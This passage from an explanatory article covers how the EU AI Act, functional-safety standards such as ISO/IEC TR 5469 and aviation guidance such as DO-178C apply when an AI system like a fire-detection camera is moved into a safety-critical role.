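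These duties include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act. The training and test data must also reflect the specific setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. It would be hard to show that photographs from the web meet this requirement for the cable-room camera.

The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Careful sellers of cheap cameras will probably include that exclusion in their manuals. The Act also exempts most suppliers of free and open-source components, though not suppliers of general-purpose AI models, from its requirement for a written agreement to share information. A European plant could therefore have the same trouble as an American one in reconstructing how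 an open dataset was assembled.

Whether the camera becomes high-risk depends on its function. The 2024 text covers safety components used in operating critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Its introductory notes give fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example, so a camera protecting a power station's cables could plausibly qualify. The Act also covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, if the law on those products requires an outside body to assess them. In the 2024 text, these products include machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. The flaw detector is a less obvious case because it inspects a pipe but is not part of it.

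The EU amended the Act in 2026, including the dates when the high-risk duties take effect. An operator planning a change of use has to check the amended text for its category of equipment.

### Functional safety and aviation

Outside nuclear power, many engineers would look first to functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how AI fits into them. It classifies a system by AI's role, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on safety. It separately classifies the AI technology by whether existing safety methods are sufficient, need additions or can't provide adequate assurance.

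When the fire model moves from the workshop to the cable room, its technology class may stay the same, but its role in safety changes from slight to direct. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can guide analysis of this change but not require it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, but these bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract calls for them.

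Aviation has long had rules for moving conventional software between aircraft. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, a company that installs existing software in a different aircraft has to reconsider the software's safety role in that aircraft. If a failure would now have worse consequences, the company must bring the old development evidence up to the more demanding level. A nuclear plant has to make a similar upgrade when it gives commercial software a safety function.

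EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, have worked on a joint document for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to extend the industry's development and certification practice to trained models, where the evidence has to include the data and the operating conditions. Like DO-178C, it is a recognised way of satisfying the law only once an aviation authority accepts it. A manufacturer that follows it still has to show the authority that the model is safe in the specific aircraft.
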